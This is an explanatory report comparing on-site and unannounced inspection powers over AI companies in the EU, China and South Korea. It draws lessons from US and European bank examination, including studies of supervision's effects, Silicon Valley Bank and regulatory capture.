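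Once inside, officials can examine and copy books, data and other records. They can also ask staff for explanations, orally or in writing, and record the answers. Questioning staff on site is much more useful than sending a written request, which the company's lawyers may answer. For example, an inspector can ask a support manager when users first complained about a fault, then ask a colleague the same question before the two have conferred.

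Officials may also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. A sealed door keeps people away from paper files, but someone could still change files on a server remotely. The AI Office's power to order a company to retain data is probably more useful for digital records.

If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help and can call in the police. The AI Office can also fine the company, in the same bracket as for breaches of the Act's transparency rules. 高 (2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the maximum fine is the same as for model providers. To make a company submit to an inspection, the Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, or about €55 million a day, the penalty could reach €2.7 million for each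 day it kept the inspectors out.

### What the national judge can review

If national law requires a judge to authorise entry, the AI Office must apply for authorisation. It may also apply as a precaution. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. To check this, the judge can ask why the Office suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be and how the company was involved. But the judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the decision to inspect was lawful.

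These rules are easier to satisfy when officials already suspect a breach. Article 75a lets the AI Office carry out any inspection its tasks require, whether or not it suspects one. But an official who had picked a company at random would have little to tell a judge who asked for grounds for suspicion. Random inspections help deter breaches that nobody has reported, but they may be the hardest to arrange in countries that require authorisation.

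The AI Office can't use the broader wording of the 2019 Regulation to avoid these limits. A recital to the Omnibus, part of the explanatory text at its start, states that the Office must respect the conditions in Article 75a and the articles after it where they specify a power.

### A visit to a chatbot company

A hypothetical company in San Francisco trains its own model and sells a chatbot built on it to European users. Its engineers and servers are in California. Its only European office, in Dublin, employs 80 people in sales, customer support and legal work. Because the company makes both the model and the chatbot, the AI Office supervises both. Users have complained that the chatbot sometimes claims to be a person, although the Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The AI Office decides to visit the Dublin office without warning.

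The inspectors' questions all concern the chatbot as a product. They can ask whether it identifies itself, when the support team first heard that it didn't, and who decided what to do about it. They can read the complaints and copy the instructions given to the chatbot, if those are in Dublin. They could also inspect for breaches of the Act's bans, including the ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

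Inspectors might also want to know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, how the company protects the weights from theft, or whether engineers used the model for two weeks before the safety team tested it. The Act addresses such risks through its duties on model providers, which the Commission enforces with the requests and evaluations in Articles 91 to 93. If an inspector asked about these matters in Dublin, the company's lawyers could object that the questions were unrelated to the stated purpose of the visit.

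The two sets of questions overlap. Suppose an inspector reading the complaints finds an email in which an engineer blames a new version of the model, released before testing was finished. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", and that Regulation, the AI Act, also contains the rules on models. The Office could therefore argue that the email entitles it to send a formal request about the model. The company would probably reply that the inspection concerned only the chatbot. Court rulings from other fields, such as competition law, may influence how the dispute is resolved.

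### Engineers in California

The AI Office may enter only premises in the EU. In Dublin it can question a sales manager face to face, but the engineers who could explain the fault are about 8,000 kilometres away. If the company had no European office, the inspectors might have no premises to enter.

The AI Office can reach records held abroad more easily than it can reach people there. The 2019 Regulation lets an authority demand documents and data wherever the company stores them, so the AI Office can order the company to send files from California. It is less clear which records inspectors can examine themselves. Article 75a lets them examine records on any medium, but it does not repeat the Regulation's wording about where the records are stored. If an employee in Dublin can open the complaints database on a laptop, the inspectors have a strong argument for seeing what the employee sees,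 even if the database is in Oregon.

The company might have good reasons to give its Dublin staff fewer access rights, since a thief could not then use their accounts to open sensitive files. But this would also leave inspectors in Dublin with little beyond sales contracts and complaints.

Servers in Europe raise a further difficulty because many companies keep them in rented space in other firms' data centres. The 2019 Regulation covers premises that a company "uses" for its business, which seems to include a rented server room. Article 75a refers to the business premises, land or property "of the operator concerned", and a company could argue that this excludes another firm's building. The AI Office could not simply rely on the 2019 wording.

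Outside the EU, the AI Office depends on financial pressure. It can order the company to answer and to retain its logs, impose daily penalties for incomplete answers, and ultimately take the chatbot off the European market. A company that wants European customers has good reason to comply, but each order gives it notice, so the AI Office would probably miss a breach that the company can repair quickly.

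### Inspecting from a distance

Remote inspection can make up for part of this. Article 74(5) lets market surveillance authorities carry out unannounced inspections remotely, and Article 75a gives the AI Office a similar power. Neither provision specifies what a remote inspection involves, so officials and companies will have to work that out.

The easiest method is to pose as a customer. The 2019 Regulation lets authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to do this remotely. An official in Brussels could open an account, ask the chatbot a thousand times whether it is human and count the false answers. The company could not prepare, because it would not know which customer was the official. This may be the best surprise check for a chatbot, and it works wherever the servers are. Like any product test, though, it would show nothing about the staff's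 conduct.

The AI Office could investigate a company's conduct by telephoning the company and ordering an engineer to share a screen and open whichever logs the officials choose. The company would have minutes to prepare instead of weeks. But the engineer would control the keyboard, and the officials would not see who else was in the room or notice a system that nobody mentioned. The company might also object that an official who searches a server in California is carrying out an inspection on American soil.

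A permanent account that let officials read certain logs at any time would come closer to an unannounced visit. Article 75a allows the AI Office to order access to a company's AI systems and explanations of them. It is unclear whether this power covers permanent access to logs, and the Office would have to show that the demand was proportionate.

### How models dropped out

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act applied the 2019 Regulation to AI systems. The European Parliament's position of June 2023, which EUR-Lex reproduces beside the Commission's text, added "and foundation models", Parliament's term for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Together with Article 14 of the 2019 Regulation, this amendment would probably have let national officials inspect a model developer's offices unannounced.

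Another of Parliament's amendments expressly allowed "unannounced on-site and remote inspections of high-risk AI systems". It also let officials acquire samples and reverse-engineer them. Parliament's draft was not entirely clear, because a model developer could have argued from this clause that surprise visits were meant only for high-risk systems.

Most of the second amendment survived in substance. The final Article 74 has no separate clause on unannounced visits, but it applies all of Article 14 and allows officials to inspect and take samples remotely. Legislators dropped the words "and foundation models" and gave models a separate regime under the Commission. That regime puts supervision in one specialised office instead of 27 countries' authorities, but it does not provide for unannounced visits.

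The AI Office's power to inspect systems predates the Omnibus. The Act's 2024 wording, which the website *EU AI Act* reproduces, already gave the Office "all the powers of a market surveillance authority" over systems that a provider builds on its own model, but the Office had no procedure for using them. Member states worked on one in the Council in early 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments, due by 26 February, from 21 of them on a second compromise text. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, that text gave inspectors access to premises, documents, employees and data comparable to what competition law allows. It also let companies decline a "simple request" for information, although they could be fined for distorting the facts if they answered. Both features are in the final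 law, but the right of entry still covers only systems.

### What inspectors can check now

The inspection powers took effect before most of the rules they were meant to enforce. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

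Even then, many older systems will fall outside the duties. A hiring tool already on the market on 1 December 2027 will have to comply only if its maker later changes the design significantly. Inspectors will therefore need the tool's version history to tell whether the rules apply. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

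For now, inspectors can look for prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules. No authority appears to have publicly reported an unannounced inspection under the AI Act. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources and lets it recover the full cost of its work from companies that break the rules.

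By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. 高 also reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. A surprise inspection under Article 75a would probably not have uncovered the break-in sooner, because the models involved were still in testing and the article covers only AI systems.

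## On-site checks of AI companies in China and South Korea

Chinese officials have tested chatbots at the offices of the companies that make them, according to press reports from 2024. These checks are part of approving a product for the public. South Korean officials have had the legal power to enter AI companies' offices since January 2026. Investigations there start from a suspected breach or a complaint, but the ministry in charge has put off most of them for at least a year.

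### Filing a chatbot in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and six other regulators issued interim measures on generative AI on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any popular chatbot could.

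When officials inspect a service, Article 19 requires the provider to cooperate and to explain the source, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithm works. The provider must also give officials the technical help and data they need, and the officials must keep business secrets confidential. The article does not require officials to suspect a breach, and it does not say whether they must give notice or may enter the company's premises. It mainly creates a duty to explain, which is useful because officials can learn little from a terabyte of training text unless someone describes how the company chose it.

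The *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (text from Digital Watch) exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public. These checks therefore don't cover a powerful model that a Chinese developer keeps for its own staff, and the EU's may not either.

### The test and the pass marks

A Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to assess a service. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document of February 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard is formally a recommended one, but according to its introduction it supports filing, testing and evaluation. The organisations that drafted it include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security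 and several companies whose products it covers, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

The assessment uses three banks of questions:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
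| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last two banks make it hard for a company to satisfy the censors by having its chatbot decline anything about politics. The questions the chatbot should answer include ones on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and it fails if it refuses more than 15 of 300.

The sample of 1,000 is large enough to separate fairly similar models. A model that gives bad answers 8% of the time would pass about 99 times in 100, and one that gives them 12% of the time would pass about 3 times in 100. This assumes that the questions are a fair selection. A company assessing itself builds its own question bank, so it can meet every minimum and still choose easy questions.

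The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion of state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each core-values or discrimination risk, and 20 on each of the others. Companies also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with twice as many for each core-values risk as for each kind of discrimination. None of the 31 risks is about a model escaping its developer's control. A broad reading of "endangering national security" might cover help with a biological weapon, but the standard has no separate test for it.

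The assessment covers the company's conduct as well as its model. Assessors sample at least a tenth of the records on data sources to confirm that the company rejected any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or "unhealthy". They read at least ten sets of task logs to check whether different people labelled and reviewed the data, and they interview the manager responsible for intellectual property. They also check that the company has a safety assessment on file for every important update. The hypothetical company that tested its coding model two weeks late would pass this last check because its assessment would be on file. To catch the delay, the assessor would have to compare the assessment's date with the usage logs, which the standard does not require.

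The final standard has much more detail than an earlier draft on keeping personal and copyrighted material out of training data. In its introduction, CSET doubts whether officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so fast. Assessors now also check labels. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Park's study of South Korea's law, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026).

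### Officials at the office

The official texts do not describe what happens when officials come to test a model. The main public source on these tests still appears to be a *Financial Times* report of 17 July 2024, based largely on unnamed people involved in the process. It reported that the CAC had required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others to take part in a review, according to the extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. Officials from the CAC's local branches asked the models questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. They also looked at training data and safety procedures, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

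The account of office visits comes from an AI company in Hangzhou. It told the newspaper that the regulator had a special team that came to companies' offices to carry out the audit, according to a summary by TrendForce, a market research firm. The company failed its first review and did not know why, Euronews (2024) reported. It passed only after months of guesswork, changes to the model and conversations with other companies. The regulator and the companies named in the report had not commented when TrendForce wrote its summary.

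One company's experience can't show how often officials visit or whether every branch works the same way. Nothing in these accounts suggests the visits were unannounced, and a company waiting for approval would expect a visit. Advance notice matters less here than in a check on staff conduct, because officials mostly want to know how the model answers. The company could still show them a different model from the one it later releases, but officials can repeat the questions as ordinary users once the chatbot is public.

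When officials keep the marking secret, a company can't train its model on just the questions it failed. But the company will probably also block far more than officials would have demanded, because it has to guess what they prohibit. For instance, China's most popular chatbots decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

The Chinese system suggests that a state can test many models for content without a large staff. If marking each answer takes a minute, the human part of the standard's three tests takes 1,600 minutes, or about 27 hours, which three people could finish in little more than a working day. Local branches can share the work, and companies do much of it themselves, since they must update their keywords every week and their question banks every month. Tests for dangerous capabilities are much harder to run this way, because an official can see at once that a chatbot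 has insulted the president but would need a specialist to judge whether its advice on growing a virus would work.

### South Korea's power to investigate

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 40 lets the Ministry of Science and ICT carry out "fact-finding investigations" of AI businesses, in which officials can enter a company's offices and examine its ledgers and documents. Asia Economy reported that the ministry added the article in November 2024, on the day a parliamentary subcommittee discussed the bill, and that lawmakers passed it without much debate. The ministry told lawmakers that it wanted the power to deal with problems such as deepfake crimes. However, the Act does not apply to ordinary users, who Park says make most deepfakes.

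Article 40 lets the ministry investigate if it finds or suspects a breach, or receives a report or complaint of one, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The breach must concern the duties to label AI-generated content, to manage the safety risks of the most powerful systems, or to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk systems. Officials therefore can't use Article 40 for routine examinations. But a complaint is easy to make, so this condition may not restrict them much.

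Other rules narrow the power further. The safety duties apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, use state-of-the-art technology and could have broad effects on life, safety or basic rights. Park found that no Korean model had reached the computing threshold and that only a few American ones probably had. An American developer may have little in Seoul to inspect. The Act requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative, but this can be a law firm, according to a later report in Asia Economy.

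The ministry has also interpreted "high-impact" so narrowly that, by its own account, few products other than highly automated cars now qualify. It treats an employer that uses a hiring tool as a "user" whom the Act protects, so the duties fall on the tool's maker and seller. EU inspectors can visit such an employer, but Korean investigators would have to learn about the employer's use of the tool from the company that sold it. For now, investigators can probably use Article 40 most often to enforce the labeling duty.

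Article 40 provides for document requests and visits but does not expressly allow officials to test a model. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, proposed filling this gap by letting the country's AI Safety Institute test models already in use.

### What refusal costs

South Korea's AI Basic Act does not appear to set a fine for refusing entry to investigators. FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* lists the three breaches for which the Act allows fines: failing to appoint a local representative, failing to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, and disobeying an order to correct another violation. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that a company that breaks the rules on high-impact AI is fined only if it then disobeys such an order. Refusing entry would make it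 harder for the ministry to establish the violation needed for an order.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A foreign company with a yearly turnover of a trillion won, one of the thresholds for having to appoint a representative, would pay at most 0.003% of its turnover. Even if the ministry caught every breach, the fine alone would deter only companies that stood to save less than $20,000 by breaking the law. The ministry's power to order a company to stop the violation matters more, because a company can lose that much in minutes if its service is suspended.

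### Objections and the grace period

Korean startups feared the disruption from an investigation more than the fine. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* described Article 40 as one of the law's most controversial provisions and reported concern that a single investigation could cripple a small company. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and other large companies, asked the ministry to clarify how it would use its powers. CCIA (2025), another American technology industry group, listed procedure among its "serious concerns" about the Act's draft implementing decree.

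The ministry first offered exceptions in its draft decree of September 2025, which allowed officials to skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence or if a complaint was unjustified. According to Asia Economy, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that startups felt "significant pressure" and that the ministry was considering a grace period. A lawmaker had already tried and failed to delay the Act for three years, and the National Human Rights Commission opposed any postponement.

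The ministry settled on a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, though companies' duties still apply during it. According to Park, the ministry will investigate during this period only in cases with significant issues, such as loss of life or human rights abuses. The US government's International Trade Administration also says the grace period doesn't cover exceptional cases. If an engineer reported a similarly late test at a developer above the computing threshold, the report could trigger Article 40, since the safety duties cover a system's whole lifecycle. But if nobody was hurt, the ministry would probably not investigate until the grace period ends, in January 2027 at the earliest.

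No investigation under Article 40 appears to have become public. The rules may change before the ministry starts using them regularly. The ministry has opened an early review of the Act, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. In August 2026, the Business Software Alliance asked it to delay a detailed notice on the safety duties until the revision is finished (BSA, 2026).

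### Notice and remedies

Surprise visits are possible in both countries, but South Korea has clearer rules on them. Its general statute on administrative investigations requires officials to give written notice seven days before a visit, unless they judge that a warning would let the company destroy evidence. The exception matters for breaches that a company could fix within the seven days. China's interim measures set no notice period.

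A Korean company can have a lawyer or other expert present during the investigation and can challenge an order in court. Chinese companies can in principle seek administrative review or sue, but the interim measures contain no procedure for contesting a failed test. The Hangzhou company's remedy was to change its model and try again. A Korean provider can normally keep selling its product while officials investigate, but a Chinese company still waiting for approval has no public product to sell.

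## How bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors work

American bank examiners visit every bank on a regular cycle, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. They read its loan files, question its staff and order it to fix problems. AI developers in the EU and South Korea face no examinations this regular. Bank examinations have existed long enough for economists to measure their effects, and some of the failures are well known.

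Three federal agencies share bank supervision with state regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the other state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* reports that at the end of 2025 it oversaw 3,316 community banking organisations with combined assets of $3.1 trillion, and eight giant banks with $16.7 trillion. Examiners typically spend a few weeks at a small bank every year or so, but they work with the eight giants year-round.

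### An ordinary examination

Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for small banks in good condition. Some weeks before the examination, the examiner in charge reads the last report and the bank's quarterly financial statements to decide which parts of the business need the most attention. The bank then gets a list of documents to prepare, such as board minutes, lending policies, internal audit reports and a list of all its loans, so it usually knows when the examiners are coming.

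Examiners can't read every loan file, so they take a sample. Suppose a bank has 4,000 business loans. The team might pick the largest ones, those with late payments, some recent ones and some of the rest. For each loan, an examiner checks the borrower's accounts, the payment record and the valuation of the collateral, then decides whether the bank has graded the loan fairly. If the bank graded 100 sampled loans as sound and the examiners disagree about 12 of them, they will also doubt the grades on the loans they didn't sample. They may widen the sample and tell the bank to set aside more money for losses, which reduces its profit.

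Bank examiners interview loan officers, risk managers and auditors, partly to find out whether staff follow the written policies. They present their conclusions to managers at an exit meeting and then send a report to the board.

### The rating

The examination ends in a rating, which the agencies keep confidential. Most banks receive a CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component and the bank as a whole from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A bad rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premium and hinder mergers. For banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve uses a separate scale to rate capital, liquidity, and governance and controls.

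The management score requires the most judgement. Two examiners measuring a bank's capital should reach the same figure, but they may disagree about whether its board asks enough questions. Bankers have long complained about this subjectivity, and supporters of supervision reply that bad management is often visible before losses are.

### Orders to fix things

When examiners find a serious deficiency, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential written instruction to fix it. If the problem is urgent, they issue a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank draws up a plan with deadlines, and the examiners track its progress. At the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve had 121 such findings open at the eight giant banks, about 15 each. It had 1,007 open at community banking organisations, about one for every three organisations.

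A bank that is slow to fix problems can face an informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding in which its board promises specific repairs. Formal actions include written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines. Supervisors can also restrict a bank's growth, dividends or acquisitions. The Federal Reserve publishes formal actions but generally not informal ones (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*). Most of the pressure is therefore out of public view, and a bank has good reason to settle a problem while only its examiners know about it.

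### Teams that stay

Until the early 1990s, examiners mostly judged a bank's condition on a single date each year. They then began to focus more on how banks manage risk, which they could not judge well from an annual visit. The largest banks now have permanently assigned examiners. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest. The OCC has traditionally given its teams desks inside the big banks, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

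A permanent team reads the bank's internal risk reports, some daily, and regularly meets everyone from directors to trading-desk managers. It also carries out several examinations a year, each on a particular subject. After a few years, its members know which committee really makes the decisions and whose warnings the executives tend to ignore. An outsider would struggle to learn this through a formal request, because they would not know to ask for it.

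### A narrower job since 2025

The Trump administration's regulators have told examiners to concentrate on threats to a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* reports that it dropped reputation risk from its examinations in June 2025. That autumn the Federal Reserve issued principles that warn examiners against "excessive attention to processes". Sweet (2025) reported for the Associated Press that trade groups praised the principles and the previous head of supervision criticised them.

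The OCC and the FDIC went further and put the change into a joint rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. The rule requires examiners to prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation (OCC, 2026). Examiners must now tie each finding to objective facts and a material financial risk, according to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The FDIC had told its staff to start working this way in December 2025, before the rule was final (Bloomberg Law, *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule*, 2026). Smaller problems now lead to "observations", which do not bind the bank.

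The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has made similar changes. In February 2026 it began reviewing every open finding on banks' safety and soundness, and it has closed or downgraded those that do not meet the new standard. It has also changed its definition of a "well-managed" large bank, so a larger share of banks now qualifies, though none had to improve.

Two other changes affect how much examiners find out for themselves. Federal Reserve examiners should accept the finding of a bank's internal auditors that a problem has been fixed, if those auditors are good enough, according to the Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (2026), a Reuters summary. The Federal Reserve has also cut back "horizontal" reviews, in which examiners study the same issue at many banks at once. These reviews let a supervisor compare ten banks' answers and see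 which one is unusual, though banks regard them as fishing expeditions.

Critics quoted by Reuters fear that examiners will now overlook control lapses that later cause losses. The change is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects, but evidence exists of what happened when banks got less or more supervision in the past.

### The year the supervisors quit

In September 1983 a regional regulator of thrifts (savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers) moved its office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors remained to oversee almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche 2018) uses the episode as a natural experiment, because the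 thrifts' own condition had not caused the move and the federal rules stayed the same.

Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many of the rest lasted only part of a day. Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the move. By the end of 1985, the thrifts with little supervision had increased the share of risky property loans in their assets by about 7 percentage points more than the others had. They also grew 15% to 21% faster and used accounting devices that made their capital look healthier than it was.

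Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. They call this calculation naive, and it depends on several earlier estimates. The finding about risky loans is more robust. It holds when Texas, where a property boom might have explained it, is excluded. Commercial banks in the same district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. The extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived, and the examinations led to more than 500 criminal referrals.

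The supervisors who resigned had visited thrifts, judged their managers and pressed their boards to change course. Fewer of the district's examiners left, but they reported to Washington and mostly looked for breaches of technical rules. Examinations also fell, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of having fewer examinations. But it suggests that rules alone did little to restrain thrifts when hardly anyone was there to use judgement.

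### More attention than a bank's size deserves

A shortage of supervisors is an extreme case. Hirtle and colleagues asked whether extra supervision helps when every bank already gets some. This is normally hard to tell because examiners spend more time on risky banks, which can make supervision look harmful. The study avoids this problem by using an accident of geography. The Federal Reserve has twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913, and each pays special attention to its own largest banks. A medium-sized bank may be among the five largest in the St Louis district but would be far from the top in New York.

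Time records for 2006 to 2014 confirmed that banks at the top of their district received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and rating would predict. Compared with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, the top-ranked banks had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending and steadier earnings, without slower growth or lower profits. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings.

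The result is encouraging, but Hirtle and colleagues could not observe what the examiners did with the extra hours or how skilled they were. The matching also excluded the largest banks because no other district has a comparable bank. The study therefore doesn't show whether permanent teams make those banks safer.

### Surprise visits in Italy

The Bank of Italy inspects small mutual banks without warning. Each year a computer program ranks the eligible banks, and the number of inspectors available in each region limits how many are inspected. Between 2010 and 2017, an average of 77 eligible banks a year were inspected and 66 were not. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, found no significant differences between the two groups before the inspections, so they treat the choice as nearly random. Inspectors can read credit applications, collateral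 records and the bank's emails with borrowers, which banks don't include in their routine reports.

Soon after a visit, inspected banks classed about 3.6% more loans as bad and set aside more money for losses. The loans had not suddenly got worse, so the banks had probably been hiding losses, often by lending more to failing companies to keep them in business. The banks' total lending fell by about 2.3% and recovered after seven quarters. Only weak companies got less credit, while healthy ones got more. Board members also became more likely to leave, and banks hired more people for internal control.

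The study compares a surprise visit with no visit, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the surprise. Large banks in the euro area get formal notice of inspections, and the inspections still seem to change their behavior. *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, a European Central Bank working paper by Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, followed 22 banks that had on-site inspections of their commercial property loans in 2021 and 2022. Relative to uninspected banks, the inspected banks raised their reserves as a share of bad property loans by 12 to 14 percentage points, and the increase lasted at least two years. The effect of a desk-based review of 15 other banks faded after two quarters.

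The follow-up may explain part of the difference. The inspections led to 297 required or recommended measures, more than 13 per bank, compared with about five per bank for the desk reviews. Supervisors had also chosen the banks by risk, and Jo and colleagues warn against treating the results as proof of causation.

### Two examiners, one bank

A bank's rating depends on which examiner gives it. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a schedule set by law, so neither can choose to examine a bank when it is doing badly. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the same banks received from each. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who were more likely to upgrade them, partly undoing the downgrades. The gap was widest for the management score, where examiners have the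 most discretion.

Leniency was associated with bank problems and may have caused them. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners had more bank failures, and banks with a wider gap between their state and federal ratings were more likely to get into serious trouble later. Banks also made small improvements before federal examinations were due.

American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that state regulators objected to some of the data and complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system. The complaint is partly fair, but the alternating schedule makes a gap this large hard to dismiss. For a new regulator, the study is a warning that the same examination power, under the same law, can produce quite different results depending on who holds it.

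### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank found many of its problems but did not prevent its collapse. The California bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion. By the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, customers had asked for another $100 billion.

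In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of how it had supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the review. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers had. In November 2021 examiners had issued six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals. In 2022 they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit, and lowered its rating. After that they began preparing a memorandum of understanding, and were still working on it when the bank collapsed in March 2023.

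Barr concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and did not do enough to make it fix the problems they found. They had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk for several years but issued no finding on them until late 2022. Staff told the reviewers that, under earlier leadership, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In the formula for when cheating pays, the chance of getting caught was high, but the delay reduced the effective penalty to almost zero.

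Supporters of the 2025 and 2026 changes can cite this case because examiners wrote up governance failings while a plain financial risk grew in the bond portfolio. Opponents can answer that a bank with a weak board and poor internal audit was the kind that would mishandle such a risk, and that an examiner would now find it harder to issue those warnings. Delay is a problem on either view, and a narrower list of findings will help only if examiners enforce the remaining ones faster.

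### Too close to the bank

The best-known objection to permanent teams is that examiners come to see things the bank's way. Economists call this capture. An examiner may hope for a better-paid job at the bank. Someone who has spent three years among clever and friendly bankers may also find it awkward to tell them they are wrong.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why it had missed the build-up to the financial crisis. His confidential report described staff who deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. Two years later she released secret recordings of meetings, including one in which colleagues who had doubts about a Goldman transaction discussed how gently to raise them. The New York Fed denied that it had fired Segarra for being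 too tough, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

At Wells Fargo, where staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the OCC's resident examiners learned in early 2010 of about 700 internal complaints about sales practices. A 2017 internal OCC review found no evidence that they had pressed the bank to explain the cause. The Los Angeles Times reported on the unauthorized accounts in 2013, but they became a national scandal only in 2016, when the bank settled with regulators. The examiners may have been busy, or may have believed the executive who told them that the number of complaints proved staff felt free to report problems. Nobody has shown that friendship with the bank's staff explains the lapse.

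Regulators try to prevent capture mainly by rotating examiners. The Federal Reserve and the OCC generally replace the heads of large-bank teams after about five years. Federal law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the agency, from working for a bank they recently supervised. Outside reviewers can test a team's judgement, and the Bank of Italy builds a check into every inspection. Its teams for mutual banks typically have three inspectors from Rome and two from the local office, and a local inspector can't lead the team.

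A drawback of rotation is that each new examiner has to learn the bank from scratch. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) summarises a study which found that banks took on more debt relative to their capital after a regulator closed field offices. The effect was stronger where the closure meant a longer drive for the examiners. The researchers think that nearby examiners pick up information that does not appear in the financial statements, and that this outweighs the drawbacks of being local.

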